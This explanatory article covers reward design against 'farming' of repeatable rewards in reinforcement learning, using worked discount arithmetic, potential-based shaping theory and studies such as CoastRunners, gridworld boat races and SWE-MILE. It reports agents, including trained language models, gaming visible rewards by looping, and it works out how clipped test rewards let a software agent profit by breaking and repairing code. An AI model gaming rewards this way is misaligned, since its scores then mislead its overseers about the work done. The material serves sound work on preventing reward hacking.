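# Reward designs and diagnostics that stop agents from farming repeatable rewards

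## What a repeatable reward is and when collecting it beats finishing the task

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated room or a folder of source code. At each step it observes the environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action for each observation, and is now usually a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting position to success, failure or a time limit, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode. Training changes the policy to increase the average return, so the designer's idea of the task affects training only through the reward.

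Most training algorithms give later rewards less weight. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step the agent has to wait. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, γ = 0.99 reduces a reward of 1 to 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which gives the agent a reason to hurry. Discounting also amounts to assuming that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at every step. Under that assumption, the interaction lasts about 100 more steps on average when γ = 0.99, and about 1,000 when γ = 0.999.

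Farming becomes possible when a designer rewards an agent for more than finishing the task. The completion reward is given for finishing the task, and an intermediate reward is any reward given earlier to guide learning. A reward is repeatable if the agent can collect it more than once in an episode by repeating an action or returning to a state. An agent is farming if it keeps collecting a repeatable reward instead of completing the task. Camping is farming by staying in one place or a small set of states.

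### The boat in the lagoon

The standard example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is the first-hand account. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced closely enough, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

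The trained agent found an isolated lagoon, where it steered the boat in a large circle and kept knocking over the same three targets, timing each pass to arrive just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Even so, the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than anyone can score by completing the course normally.

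The agent had therefore learned the game very well by the only measure it trained on. It could keep scoring in the lagoon because the targets came back. If each one had stayed down after the first hit, the boat would have scored only three times there and would have had to go elsewhere for more points.

### Why pay anything before the finish

Rewarding only completion would remove the repeatable reward, but an untrained agent acts more or less at random and may never complete the task. If it never does, every episode returns zero, and the algorithm has no basis for preferring one action to another. Suppose a task has six stages and the untrained agent has a one in ten chance of getting through each. It will complete the task in about one episode in a million. With a small reward for the first stage, about one episode in ten gives the algorithm something to learn from.

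This is why designers often use intermediate rewards. A reward that matches the task exactly tends to be sparse, for example 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes how experts replace it with a denser one that they adjust by trial and error. *Tev* (2026), a paper on training agents for long workflows, reports a case where a sparse reward failed. Its training method groups several attempts at a task and learns from the differences in reward within each group. The completion reward was 0 on all 192 attempts, so none of the 24 groups had any differences to learn from.

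Intermediate rewards can also change which policy is best. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the targets in CoastRunners as intermediate rewards that changed the best policy from racing to going in circles. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) says that every added reward term gives the policy something new to exploit. But removing, shrinking or delaying those terms pushes the agent back towards long stretches of zero reward, so every measure against farming has to be judged partly by how much it slows learning.

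### What a loop is worth

Take a loop of k steps that pays r each time the agent comes round. The first payment counts for r·γ^k, the next for r·γ^(2k), and so on. The series is geometric, and its sum is

r·γ^k / (1 − γ^k).

Finishing after T steps for a completion reward B is worth B·γ^T. So looping forever beats going straight to the finish whenever

r·γ^k / (1 − γ^k) > B·γ^T.

Suppose each pass through the loop takes 10 steps and gives a reward of 1, and the finish is 50 steps away. At γ = 0.99, looping forever is worth 9.46 and the finishing reward B is discounted by γ^50 = 0.605, so farming gives a higher return than finishing unless B exceeds about 15.6. At γ = 0.999, the loop is worth 99.5 and the threshold for B is about 105. The threshold also rises with distance. If the finish is 200 steps away, it goes from 15.6 to about 71 at γ = 0.99.

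The same inequality determines whether the agent gains by completing one more loop before heading for the finish. The delay reduces its return by B·γ^T·(1 − γ^k), and the loop adds r·γ^k. Requiring the gain to exceed the loss gives the condition above after rearrangement. If one loop is worth the delay, so is the next, and with no time limit the agent postpones the finish indefinitely.

Lowering the discount factor doesn't reliably prevent farming, because it shrinks the distant reward for finishing as well as the distant farming payments. In the example, the threshold that the finishing reward B must exceed is lowest, at about 12.2, near γ = 0.978, and is back up to about 104 by γ = 0.9. If B is below 12.2, farming wins at every discount factor. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for problems with costs instead of rewards in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to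 Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*. They show that where a cycle exists, some combination of costs and discount factor makes the best discounted plan repeat forever without reaching the goal, even though the goal is reachable. Their example is a row of six cells in which steps cost more closer to the goal. Reaching the goal costs 15 in total before discounting, while staying at the far end costs 1 per step forever, but at any discount factor below about 0.916, staying has the lower discounted cost.

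### When the clock runs out

Real episodes end. With H steps available, the agent can complete at most n = H/k loops, rounded down, and the farming side of the inequality becomes

r·γ^k · (1 − γ^(nk)) / (1 − γ^k),

or simply n·r without discounting. With 100 steps in the example, farming to the end beats an immediate finish unless B exceeds roughly 10, at either discount factor. With 1,000 steps the threshold is 15.6 at γ = 0.99, where the time limit no longer makes a difference, and about 66 at γ = 0.999. A short time limit is therefore a crude defence in itself.

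It also allows a mixed plan, in which the agent loops for a while and then finishes. With 100 steps, no discounting and B = 8, going straight to the finish returns 8, looping until time runs out returns 10, and looping five times before making the 50-step trip to the finish returns 13. An agent following the mixed plan completes the task in every episode, but later than it could, so its 100 percent success rate does not reveal the looping.

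The boat race in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a suite of small test environments, is a version of CoastRunners simple enough to score by hand. The agent moves on a square track for 100 steps. It loses 1 point per step and gains 3 for entering an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The track has eight tiles around a central wall, with an arrow on every second tile, as *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) shows. An agent that drives laps and one that steps on and off a single arrow both enter an arrow on every other move. Both collect +2, −1, +2, −1 and finish on 50, and since their rewards match at every step, no discount factor can make one score higher than the other. Raising the step penalty doesn't help either, because it lowers both scores equally.

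Leike and colleagues kept a separate score, hidden from the agent, for net clockwise progress. Both of the algorithms they trained moved back and forth instead of completing the race. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the same grid to language models, in episodes of 50 steps. One large model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, drove laps without any training on the task, for a visible reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. When they trained smaller models, of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward, the models settled on moving back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest ended with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, though the 14-billion run had not fully converged. When two behaviours earn about the same visible reward, as they do here, the agent settles on the one it finds first, and moving between two tiles is easier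 to find than a full lap. Çağatan and Zhao report that no training attempt included a lap, so the algorithm had nothing to compare the back-and-forth movement with.

### Limiting each reward does not limit the sum

Clipping rewards means reducing any single reward above some limit, say 1, to that limit. This bounds the reward from any one step, but the return is a sum over steps, so an agent that receives 1 at every step still accumulates 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

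Clipping can make the problem worse because it also reduces the completion reward. In the worked example, clipping leaves the loop's reward of 1 unchanged but cuts a completion reward of 50 to 1. At γ = 0.99, a completion reward of 50 is more than enough to make finishing the better choice, but after clipping, farming earns a much higher return.

Scaling, which divides every reward by the same number, does not affect the inequality, because the inequality depends only on the ratio of B to r. Leike and colleagues scaled one agent's rewards into the range from −1 to 1, and it still dithered.

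### What each measure changes

Each measure that works against farming changes the sum of rewards through a different quantity. The table applies these measures to the 10-step loop that gives a reward of 1 per pass, with γ = 0.99 and no time limit. The last column gives the completion reward above which going straight to the finish beats looping forever.

| Measure | Rule | Worth of the endless loop | B must exceed |
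|---|---|---|---|
| None | Every round pays r | 9.46 | 15.6 |
| One-time reward | Only the first occurrence of an event in an episode pays | 0.90 | 1.5 |
| Depleting reward | The source runs out, here after three payments | 2.46 | 4.1 |
| Cap | Payments stop at a fixed number or total, here 5 | 3.74 | 6.2 |
| Count-based decay | Each payment shrinks as the count grows, here r/√n for the nth | 4.15 | 6.9 |
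| Completion gate | Intermediate rewards pay only if the episode reaches a set level of success | 0 | 0 |
| Potential-based reward | Each step pays the discounted change in a score assigned to states | 0, if the starting state scores 0 | 0 |

A depleting reward and a cap limit the agent's total reward with the same arithmetic. Depletion means the environment runs out of what is rewarded, whereas a cap leaves the supply in place but the reward function stops counting it. Decay is the weakest of these designs over long horizons. If the nth round gives r/√n, 100 rounds without discounting still add up to about 18.6r, and the total keeps growing as long as the agent repeats the loop.

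An agent can still benefit from taking the loop when rewards are finite. With a one-time reward of 1 and B = 5, the best plan is to go around the loop once, a detour of ten steps, and then finish the task, since only the completion reward is left to earn.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement, gives the example of an agent that fills in web forms. If filling a field earns a reward on its own, the model learns to fill fields repeatedly and never submits the form. The guide therefore advises rewarding the steps only if the agent achieves the real goal. This completion gate removes the incentive never to finish, but an agent that is going to succeed can still earn more by repeating steps first, unless something else limits the step rewards. The gate also withholds guidance from failed episodes, and at the start of training every episode may fail.

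Potential-based rewards, which are based on changes in a score assigned to each state, still reward the agent during failed episodes, but these rewards cancel out when the agent returns to the state where it began. *ViStep-RL* (2026) proves that, among undiscounted progress rewards, only differences in such a score cancel out this way.

### Farming at a loss

The inequality shows which of two plans is better, but it does not guarantee that training will find that plan. The clearest evidence of this comes from *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), in which an agent in a grid world had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the completion reward, the agent earned an intermediate reward for relieving three artificial "needs" that grew over time: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Some agents learned to drop the key and pick it up again, since each pick-up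 relieved the need to pick things up.

The agents earned less this way than they would have by reaching the goal. While the agent juggled the key, the other two needs rose to their maximum and lowered the return. Metoyer tested nine such trained agents on 200 layouts of the room. Their average discounted return was −0.94, and the best of their 1,749 unsuccessful episodes reached −0.54. On every layout, at least one route to the goal earned 0.97 or more. The calculation came after the experiments. In a second environment, the behaviour appeared only for a while during training, and in the first it depended on a technical setting of the algorithm.

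The needs reward could add at most 0.75 to an episode, but this limit did not ensure that agents learned the task either. When Metoyer gave agents an extra action that reset their needs directly, 2 of 80 training runs solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without the action. This exploit tampers with the reward's input, which differs from farming, but it leaves little confidence that a cap is safe just because finishing the task gives more reward.

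Designers therefore also need to watch what the agent does during training. One sign of farming is visitation concentration, which is how much of its time the agent spends in a few states. In one boat-race episode plotted by Çağatan and Zhao, the model GPT-5-mini moved only between two cells after step 36. Return decomposition, which splits the return by reward term, can expose farming even when the agent visits many states, because the share from intermediate rewards grows while the share from completion stays flat.

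## Rewards for progress that cancel over a loop: from the bicycle to software agents

An agent can farm a reward for progress by repeatedly losing ground and regaining it. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

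Suppose the reward is proportional to how much closer the bicycle gets to the goal. On a circle with a radius of 50 metres, the bicycle gets about 100 metres closer during one half of each lap and 100 metres further away during the other. If moving away carries no penalty, the agent earns as much from ten laps as from riding all the way to the goal, and it can keep circling to earn more.

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions leading to a goal. Each step earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. With a bonus of 3 for every step toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still earns −1. A round trip between two neighbouring positions therefore earns 1, and without discounting, enough round trips will earn more than any completion reward. If every step back also carries a penalty of 3, the round trip earns −2, the same as before the designer added the bonus.

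### Why the sum cancels

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this bookkeeping into a general rule, and traced some well-known failures of intermediate rewards to designs that break it. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually a rough estimate of how good it is to be there. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the following reward on top of the task's own:

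F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see what this adds to the return, discount the reward at step t:

γ^t·F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = γ^(t+1)·Φ(s_{t+1}) − γ^t·Φ(s_t).

The first term on the right reappears at the next step with a minus sign. Every potential between the first and last states therefore cancels, and after T steps the sum is

γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

The agent can't influence Φ(s_0), because the episode starts in s_0. If the episode ends in a terminal state (one that ends the task) with a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s_0) by any route. If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, the other term goes to zero as γ^T shrinks, and the total is again −Φ(s_0). The intermediate reward therefore adds the same amount to every plan from a given starting state, so it can't change which plan is best.

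By the theorem, the same policies are optimal with and without the added reward, whatever potential the designer chooses. The proof uses the value of each action, which is the expected return from taking it and then acting as well as possible. Adding F lowers the value of every action available in state s by the same Φ(s), so their order stays the same. As Klassen points out, the return of every policy, good or bad, shifts in this way, so a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal.

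The guarantee holds only if the γ in the formula matches the one in the training objective and terminal states have a potential of zero. Without discounting, every policy must also be certain to reach a terminal state eventually. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the classical result for a potential that stays fixed over time. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, report that later work extended it to changing potentials.

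*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves the converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular game, but showing that takes an argument about that game.

### Earning a reward for standing still

A potential-based reward can be positive on individual steps even when the agent stands still or goes in circles. For example, if the potential is minus the distance to the goal and γ = 0.99, an agent that stays at distance 10 receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = +0.1 at every step. The table compares four ways of behaving from that distance.

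| Behaviour | Intermediate rewards | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the goal | 1.09, 1.08, and so on down to 1.00 | 10 |
| Stands still forever | 0.10 every step | 10 |
| Steps closer and back forever | 1.09, −0.90, repeated | 10 |
| Steps away once, then stands still | −0.89, then 0.11 every step | 10 |

An agent that stands still collects a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, the same as an agent that reaches the goal. Only the agent that reaches the goal also earns the completion reward, so reaching the goal is better whenever that reward is positive. Looping cannot raise the discounted total above 10, however large the reward for a single step looks.

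The per-step rewards can look absurd when distances are large. At 1,000 metres from the goal, this potential gives a stationary bicycle 10 per step, and a bicycle riding directly away still earns a positive reward unless it covers more than about 10.1 metres in one step. Müller and Kudenko show that some steps get the wrong sign under any continuous potential. Small retreats are rewarded when potentials are negative, and small advances are penalised when they are positive. The total remains correct, but an agent that has just started learning responds to individual steps before it can estimate the total well.

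### What breaks the cancellation

A time limit can end an episode in a state whose potential is not zero, which leaves γ^T·Φ(s_T) in the sum. This is harmless in the example above, because an agent that stands still for 100 steps collects 6.3 instead of 10. It causes a problem if the potential is 10 minus the distance to the goal, but zero at the goal itself. An agent can then walk to the cell next to the goal, where the potential is 9, wait there until time runs out at step 100, and keep 9γ^100, or 3.29. An agent that finishes in ten steps gets no net intermediate reward and a completion reward worth 0.904B, so waiting is better unless B exceeds about 3.64. Müller and Kudenko therefore require the potential to be zero at the cut-off as well, which makes the last step subtract the 9.

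If rewards are summed without discounting but the formula still contains γ = 0.99, the agent can earn more by standing still than by reaching the goal. At distance 10, it collects 0.1 per step without limit by standing still, while walking to the goal yields 10.45 in undiscounted intermediate reward. Standing still overtakes walking after 105 steps. Setting γ = 1 in the formula fixes this, because standing still then earns nothing. The opposite mismatch, using plain differences in a discounted objective, is milder. Stepping one unit closer and then back earns 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 for one round trip and about 0.5 in total if repeated forever.

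Some designers deliberately leave a non-zero potential at the end. The training method in *Tev* scores the agent's files from 0 to 1 after each turn and rewards changes in the score, without discounting. These changes sum to the final score, so the agent keeps credit for partial work. The method multiplies the final score by 0.25 and adds a reward of 1 for completing the task, so a successful attempt earns 1.25 and a failed one earns at most 0.25. The agent can't gain from a loop because only the final state of the files counts.

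The objective has still changed. A policy that succeeds on one attempt in ten and achieves nothing on the others averages 0.125, but a policy that always gets 90 percent of the way and never succeeds averages 0.225. *Tev* acknowledges that the preference between policies can reverse like this when outcomes are uncertain. But the change also makes rewards differ between failed attempts, which the paper's training algorithm needs.

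### The same best policy, but different learning

The theorem covers which policy is best once learning is over, not whether training will find that policy or how long this will take. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, adding a potential-based reward has the same effect as adding the potential to the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is. A good potential therefore gives the agent a head start, but with a poor one the agent has to unlearn inaccurate estimates.

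The natural choice of potential is the true value of each state, since every optimal action then earns zero and every other action earns less, but even this can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko tried it on a 25-by-25 grid. When the agent's initial estimates were all 1 or all −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. With estimates starting at 0 it learned quickly, though its performance took much longer to stabilise, and starting at 0.01 solved that problem. An agent that starts at 1 finds every action worse than it estimated and has to try them all, while one that starts at −1 may settle on the first mediocre action it tries.

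In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested the gap between the two guarantees in 160 training runs with preregistered comparisons. Their agent must cross a 9-by-9 grid from one corner to the opposite one, passing through the only opening in a barrier. The barrier is a wall in SimpleCrossing and a line of lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into the lava ends the episode with no completion reward. The map changes every episode, and the time limit is 324 steps. Reaching the goal earns between 0.1 and 1, with more for faster routes. The agent has no memory and sees only the 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 block of cells in front of it.

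The experiment changed only the intermediate reward. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles, and another used the length of the shortest open path. Both equalled −1 at the start and 0 at terminal states. A third design rewarded progress in straight-line distance but did not penalize retreat, as in the first bicycle experiments. All agents learned with PPO, a widely used training algorithm, for 3 million steps.

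The table gives two success rates, each averaged over ten runs. The first is also averaged over all of training, so it is higher for agents that learn sooner. The second, in brackets, is the rate at the end of training.

| Task and view | Completion reward only | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Progress bonus, free retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.90 (0.97) | 0.88 (0.98) | 0.00 (0.00) |
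| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 (0.96) | 0.82 (0.93) | 0.65 (0.68) | – |
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 (0.76) | 0.45 (0.61) | 0.84 (0.93) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 (0.71) | 0.45 (0.71) | 0.79 (0.89) | – |

The clearest result is in the right-hand column, where none of the 20 runs with free retreat learned the task. Ten of those runs were on the wall map, where agents with no intermediate reward ended with a perfect score. The agents trained with free retreat went in loops in nearly every episode. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, counting turns, and can be worth about 2 in discounted reward, while the completion reward is at most 1. On the lava map, these agents also died less often early in training than agents with only a completion reward, in 7.7 percent of episodes against 22.5 percent. This would make sense, because an agent that dies can't collect any more reward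 from looping in that episode.

Penalizing retreat removed that failure, but whether the potential helped depended on what it measured. On the lava map, agents without an intermediate reward mostly failed because they never found the opening, and 88 percent of their timeouts ended on the near side of the lava. The shortest-path potential, which leads through the opening, sped up learning with both views, although its advantage over the completion reward alone was barely statistically significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential, which leads up to the barrier, gave no detectable benefit on this map. On the wall map with the smaller view, it slowed learning compared with no intermediate reward (p = 0.002).

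The straight-line potential also led more agents to die in lava. A negative potential that jumps to zero at a terminal state rewards the agent for entering that state, even if the state is lava. Halfway along the route, stepping into lava earns about 0.5 in intermediate reward, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Both routes receive the same total intermediate reward over a whole episode, so dying is never the best plan, but an untrained agent has not yet learned this. During the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 53 percent of episodes with the straight-line potential ended in lava, compared with 29 percent for the shortest-path potential. With the smaller view, the figures were 58 and 43 percent, compared with 19 percent for the completion reward alone.

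The most awkward result for the theorem came from the wall map with the smaller view. Three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task and went in loops until time ran out. As in the standing-still example, their undiscounted rewards were higher in an episode that timed out (2.51 to 2.77) than in one that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether this caused the failures by adding 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, which penalized standing still. Two of ten runs still never learned, so the per-step reward cannot be the whole cause. They suggest that an agent with a narrow view may struggle to estimate its return when the potential depends on a map it cannot see, or that the software's automatic rescaling of rewards interferes, but they tested neither. The experiments used two small maps, one set of training settings and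 ten runs per condition, so it is unknown how often such failures occur elsewhere.

The difficulty also arises beyond small grids. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which points are so rare that agents need a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. They tried three earlier methods for adding such a bonus without changing the best policy, including one that subtracts the whole accumulated bonus at the end of the episode. None did better than the unmodified bonus, even though the unmodified bonus can distort the objective. Their own method changes the bonus only when it would otherwise alter which action is best, and it outperformed the unmodified bonus.

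### Paying software agents for files found and tests fixed

Software tasks have a natural measure of progress, because a test suite shows which parts of a program work. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to train language models as software agents, which read code, edit files and run commands over dozens of turns. The completion reward is 1 if the final code passes the required tests and 0 otherwise. On its own, this reward gives every action in an attempt the same credit, including a correct edit in an attempt that later fails.

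For tasks where the agent must fix a reported bug, SWE-MILE combines two potentials. The first measures how many of the relevant files the agent has found. A file counts 0.2 once its path appears in search results and 1 once the agent has seen its contents. Each file keeps its highest score, so reading it again earns nothing. The second potential is the share of failing tests the agent has fixed, minus a penalty for tests it has broken. The penalty is 0.1 for breaking any test, plus 0.5 times the share of previously passing tests that now fail. The reward for an action is 0.05 times the change in the first potential plus 0.2 times the change in the second.

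Measuring the second potential involves repeating each edit in a separate copy of the project and running the tests there while the agent keeps working. This added about 2 seconds to an average attempt, in which the model spent about 327 seconds generating text.

Suppose 100 tests pass at the start and the agent breaks ten of them. The test potential falls by 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, which lowers the reward by 0.03 after weighting. Repairing all ten adds 0.03, whether the agent repairs them together or one at a time, so it gains nothing by breaking tests and then repairing them. However, SWE-MILE does not subtract the final potential, so a failed attempt keeps credit for partial progress, as in *Tev*. A completion gate would withhold that credit.

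The training algorithm also gives each action a share of the rewards that follow it, equal to 0.2 × 0.9^k for a reward k steps later. If the agent makes the repair on the next step, the breaking edit gets a total credit of −0.03 + 0.18 × 0.03 ≈ −0.025, so the agent learns to avoid that edit even though the two rewards cancel.

### Clipping changes reopens the loop

Cui and colleagues use a different rule for tasks in which the agent writes a whole software package from a specification. The potential is the number of tests passed. Because a project may have thousands of tests, they clip the change in potential at −6 and +3 before multiplying it by 0.1, which stops one edit from producing an enormous reward. They set a larger limit for losses to keep a strong penalty for breaking things.

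This works when the agent breaks and repairs the code in equally large steps. If it breaks 12 tests in one edit and repairs them all in another, it loses 6 after clipping and gains 3, for a net loss of 3. But if it repairs them three at a time, it loses 6 and gains 12. After the multiplication by 0.1, the agent has gained 0.6 even though the program is back to its original state. Clipping losses and gains at the same level wouldn't prevent this, because a large loss would still count for less than the small gains that reverse it. Clipping also changes the reward for real progress. One edit that makes 30 tests pass earns 0.3, while ten edits that each fix three tests earn 3 in total.

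SWE-MILE's method of sharing later rewards gives some protection. The breaking edit receives −0.6, plus about 0.19 from the four repairs that follow, for a total of −0.41. Even an endless series of repairs could add only 0.54, so the total would stay below zero. The margin is thin, because a very long repair would make breaking the code worthwhile if the sharing weight were 0.223 instead of 0.2. An algorithm that credited the edit with all later rewards, discounted at the same 0.9 per step, would give it +0.33 in the four-repair case.

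SWE-MILE also merges some consecutive edits to the same files and scores only their net effect, so some of these cycles would earn no reward. But merging removed only about 3 test runs per attempt and left about 27. Cui and colleagues report no comparison with and without clipping, and no case of an agent exploiting it. A safer way to limit the reward would be to compress the potential, for example by using the square root of the number of tests passed. Large jumps would then earn less, and the changes in potential would still cancel over a loop.

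They did remove other parts of the method one at a time on the bug-fixing tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on 1,952 tasks and tested it on two standard sets of 500 and 731 tasks. The table shows the average percentage solved over four attempts, with the average number of turns in brackets.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.6 (79.6) | 30.8 (85.8) |
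| Full SWE-MILE | 63.8 (81.8) | 39.3 (78.4) |
| Without either potential | 59.4 (115.5) | 34.7 (115.6) |
| Without the file potential | 62.0 (87.3) | 38.0 (87.8) |
| Without the test potential | 60.7 (96.4) | 35.8 (95.7) |
| Without sharing later rewards | 61.4 (94.4) | 38.3 (89.2) |

Removing both potentials lowered scores by 4.4 and 4.6 percentage points, and the test potential contributed more than the file potential. Cui and colleagues evaluated checkpoints every five training steps and reported the best one, so the scores are probably somewhat too high for every version. Increasing the weights on the potentials improved performance up to a point and then reduced it, more sharply for the test potential.

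The number of turns is more informative about farming. An agent that collected progress rewards in a loop would take more turns, but the agents trained with both potentials used about 30 percent fewer than those trained without them. On the package-writing tasks, where clipping leaves the loophole open, the full method also solved more and used fewer turns than GRPO, a common training method that here used only the final outcome and a penalty for badly formatted commands. On NL2Repo-Bench, one of the two test sets, the full method scored 33.1 in 90 turns, compared with 28.0 in 124 for GRPO. Its agents evidently didn't spend their time on long cycles of breaking and repairing code, though the average number of turns can't rule out occasional ones.

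## One-time rewards: crafting agents that kept repeating the paid action

Another way to stop an agent from repeatedly collecting a reward is to give it only once. SWE-MILE gives no reward for reading the same file again. A one-time reward doesn't require a measure of distance or progress, only a stored flag showing that the reward has been given. But the agent may not have access to that flag.

*Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues, 2020) compared a one-time reward with other ways of guiding agents through small crafting and hunting tasks. In one sample run, an agent had to combine wood and metal into an axe, and only its first interaction with the metal earned a reward. It picked up the metal, then kept dropping it and picking it up again until its 100 steps ran out.

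### One long run, five tasks

The experiments were mainly about learning without resets. Training normally returns the agent to a starting position after each episode, but here each agent learned in a single uninterrupted run. An agent stuck in a corner stayed there until its own actions got it out.

Four of the five tasks take place on an 8-by-8 grid. In Factory, the agent takes wood and metal from workers and makes an axe. In Hunting, it picks up an axe and catches a deer. The other two grid tasks are making salad from lettuce and carrots, and finding food while avoiding predators. The fifth task, from an existing set of test environments, is to collect green spheres and avoid poisonous red ones.

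The agent sees the 5-by-5 block of grid cells around it and the object it is carrying. It can carry one object at a time and combines two by dropping one onto the other. Its neural network has no memory, so each choice depends only on what it sees at that moment. The training algorithm, double DQN, estimates the value of each action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Co-Reyes and colleagues ran each condition ten times and tested the agents on 100 layouts of the original task.

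All the designs gave 100 for each completed task and differed in what they added.

| Design | Addition |
|---|---|
| Distance reward | −0.01 times the distance to the next subgoal, plus 1 for picking up a needed object |
| One-time reward | 1 for the first interaction with an object, −100 for dropping it |
| Environment shaping | No extra reward, but an easier world early in training |
| Environment shaping with subgoal reward | An easier world, plus 1 for interacting with an object |

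Co-Reyes and colleagues show the success rates for these designs as learning curves, without final percentages. Environment shaping did better than the reward-based designs on every task, most clearly on Hunting and Factory. They do give percentages for the effect of resets in the salad task, where agents with only the completion reward solved 0 percent of the test layouts after training without resets and 12 percent after training with them. Training in worlds that changed at random raised success to 70 percent without resets and 95 percent with them. So agents often failed at this task even when there was no intermediate reward to farm.

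The sample runs from Hunting show two other failures. An agent with the distance reward walked to the axe and then to the deer but interacted with neither. An agent with the one-time reward picked up the axe and stood still for the rest of the run. Co-Reyes and colleagues do not report how often trained agents behaved in these ways or juggled the metal.

### When could the metal pay again?

A one-time reward is usually given once per episode, but this training had no episodes. The paper doesn't specify when, if ever, the flag was reset.

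If picking up metal was rewarded only once in the whole run, that single reward of 1 could hardly have kept the agent doing it, because the algorithm learns from a store of up to 500,000 past steps, where unrewarded pick-ups would soon outnumber the rewarded one. If the flag was reset after each completed task, or for each new piece of metal, some pick-ups would have been rewarded throughout training. The agent could not have distinguished these from the unrewarded ones, because metal it has just dropped looks the same as metal it has never touched.

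A reset could therefore explain why picking up metal continued to look valuable, but not why the agent kept dropping it. According to the listed rewards, each drop carried a penalty of 100, so a cycle of dropping and picking up would lose at least 99. Even if drops had no penalty and every pick-up earned a reward, the cycle would earn only 0.5 per step. An agent trained with environment shaping made the axe in 15 steps, earning about 6.7 per step. However the flag worked, juggling the metal was not the best policy, and the agent was farming at a loss, like the agents that juggled a key in Metoyer's experiments.

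The drop penalty may have discouraged the agent from making the axe. The agent makes it by dropping one material onto the other, and if that counts as a drop, the penalty cancels the whole completion reward. An agent without memory can also get stuck in a loop that earns nothing. If it rates picking up highest when it sees metal and has empty hands, and dropping highest when it is carrying metal, it will alternate between the two until something in view changes, and nothing in the test layouts moved on its own.

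Co-Reyes and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the bias that the extra reward introduced. Separating the possible causes would require training agents without the drop penalty or with the flag visible, and they report neither experiment.

### What the agent learns without the flag

The difficulty with hidden flags extends beyond this experiment because whether a one-time reward is still available depends on what happened earlier. An agent that sees only the current observation has to give an action the same value whether or not it will still be rewarded.

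In a simple example, an agent is in a room with a button and an exit. Pressing the button earns a reward of 1 the first time and nothing after that, and the agent stays in the room. Leaving earns a completion reward of 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99. The room has two states, "not yet rewarded" and "already rewarded", which look identical unless the agent can see a flag showing which one it is in.

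With the flag visible, the agent can learn a separate value for each state. Before the payment, pressing and then leaving is worth 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, compared with 10 for leaving at once. After the payment, another press only delays the exit and lowers the exit's value from 10 to 9.9, so the agent presses once and leaves.

Without the flag, the agent has one estimate for pressing, based on the average reward over all its recorded presses. If a fraction q of those presses earned the reward, the agent estimates that pressing once more and then leaving is worth q + 9.9, which beats leaving immediately whenever q is above 0.1. The room looks the same after the press, so the agent presses again, and it estimates the value of pressing forever at q/(1 − 0.99) = 100q.

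| What the agent sees | Estimated value of pressing | Estimated value of leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag: not yet paid | 10.9 | 10 | Press |
| Flag: already paid | 9.9 | 10 | Leave |
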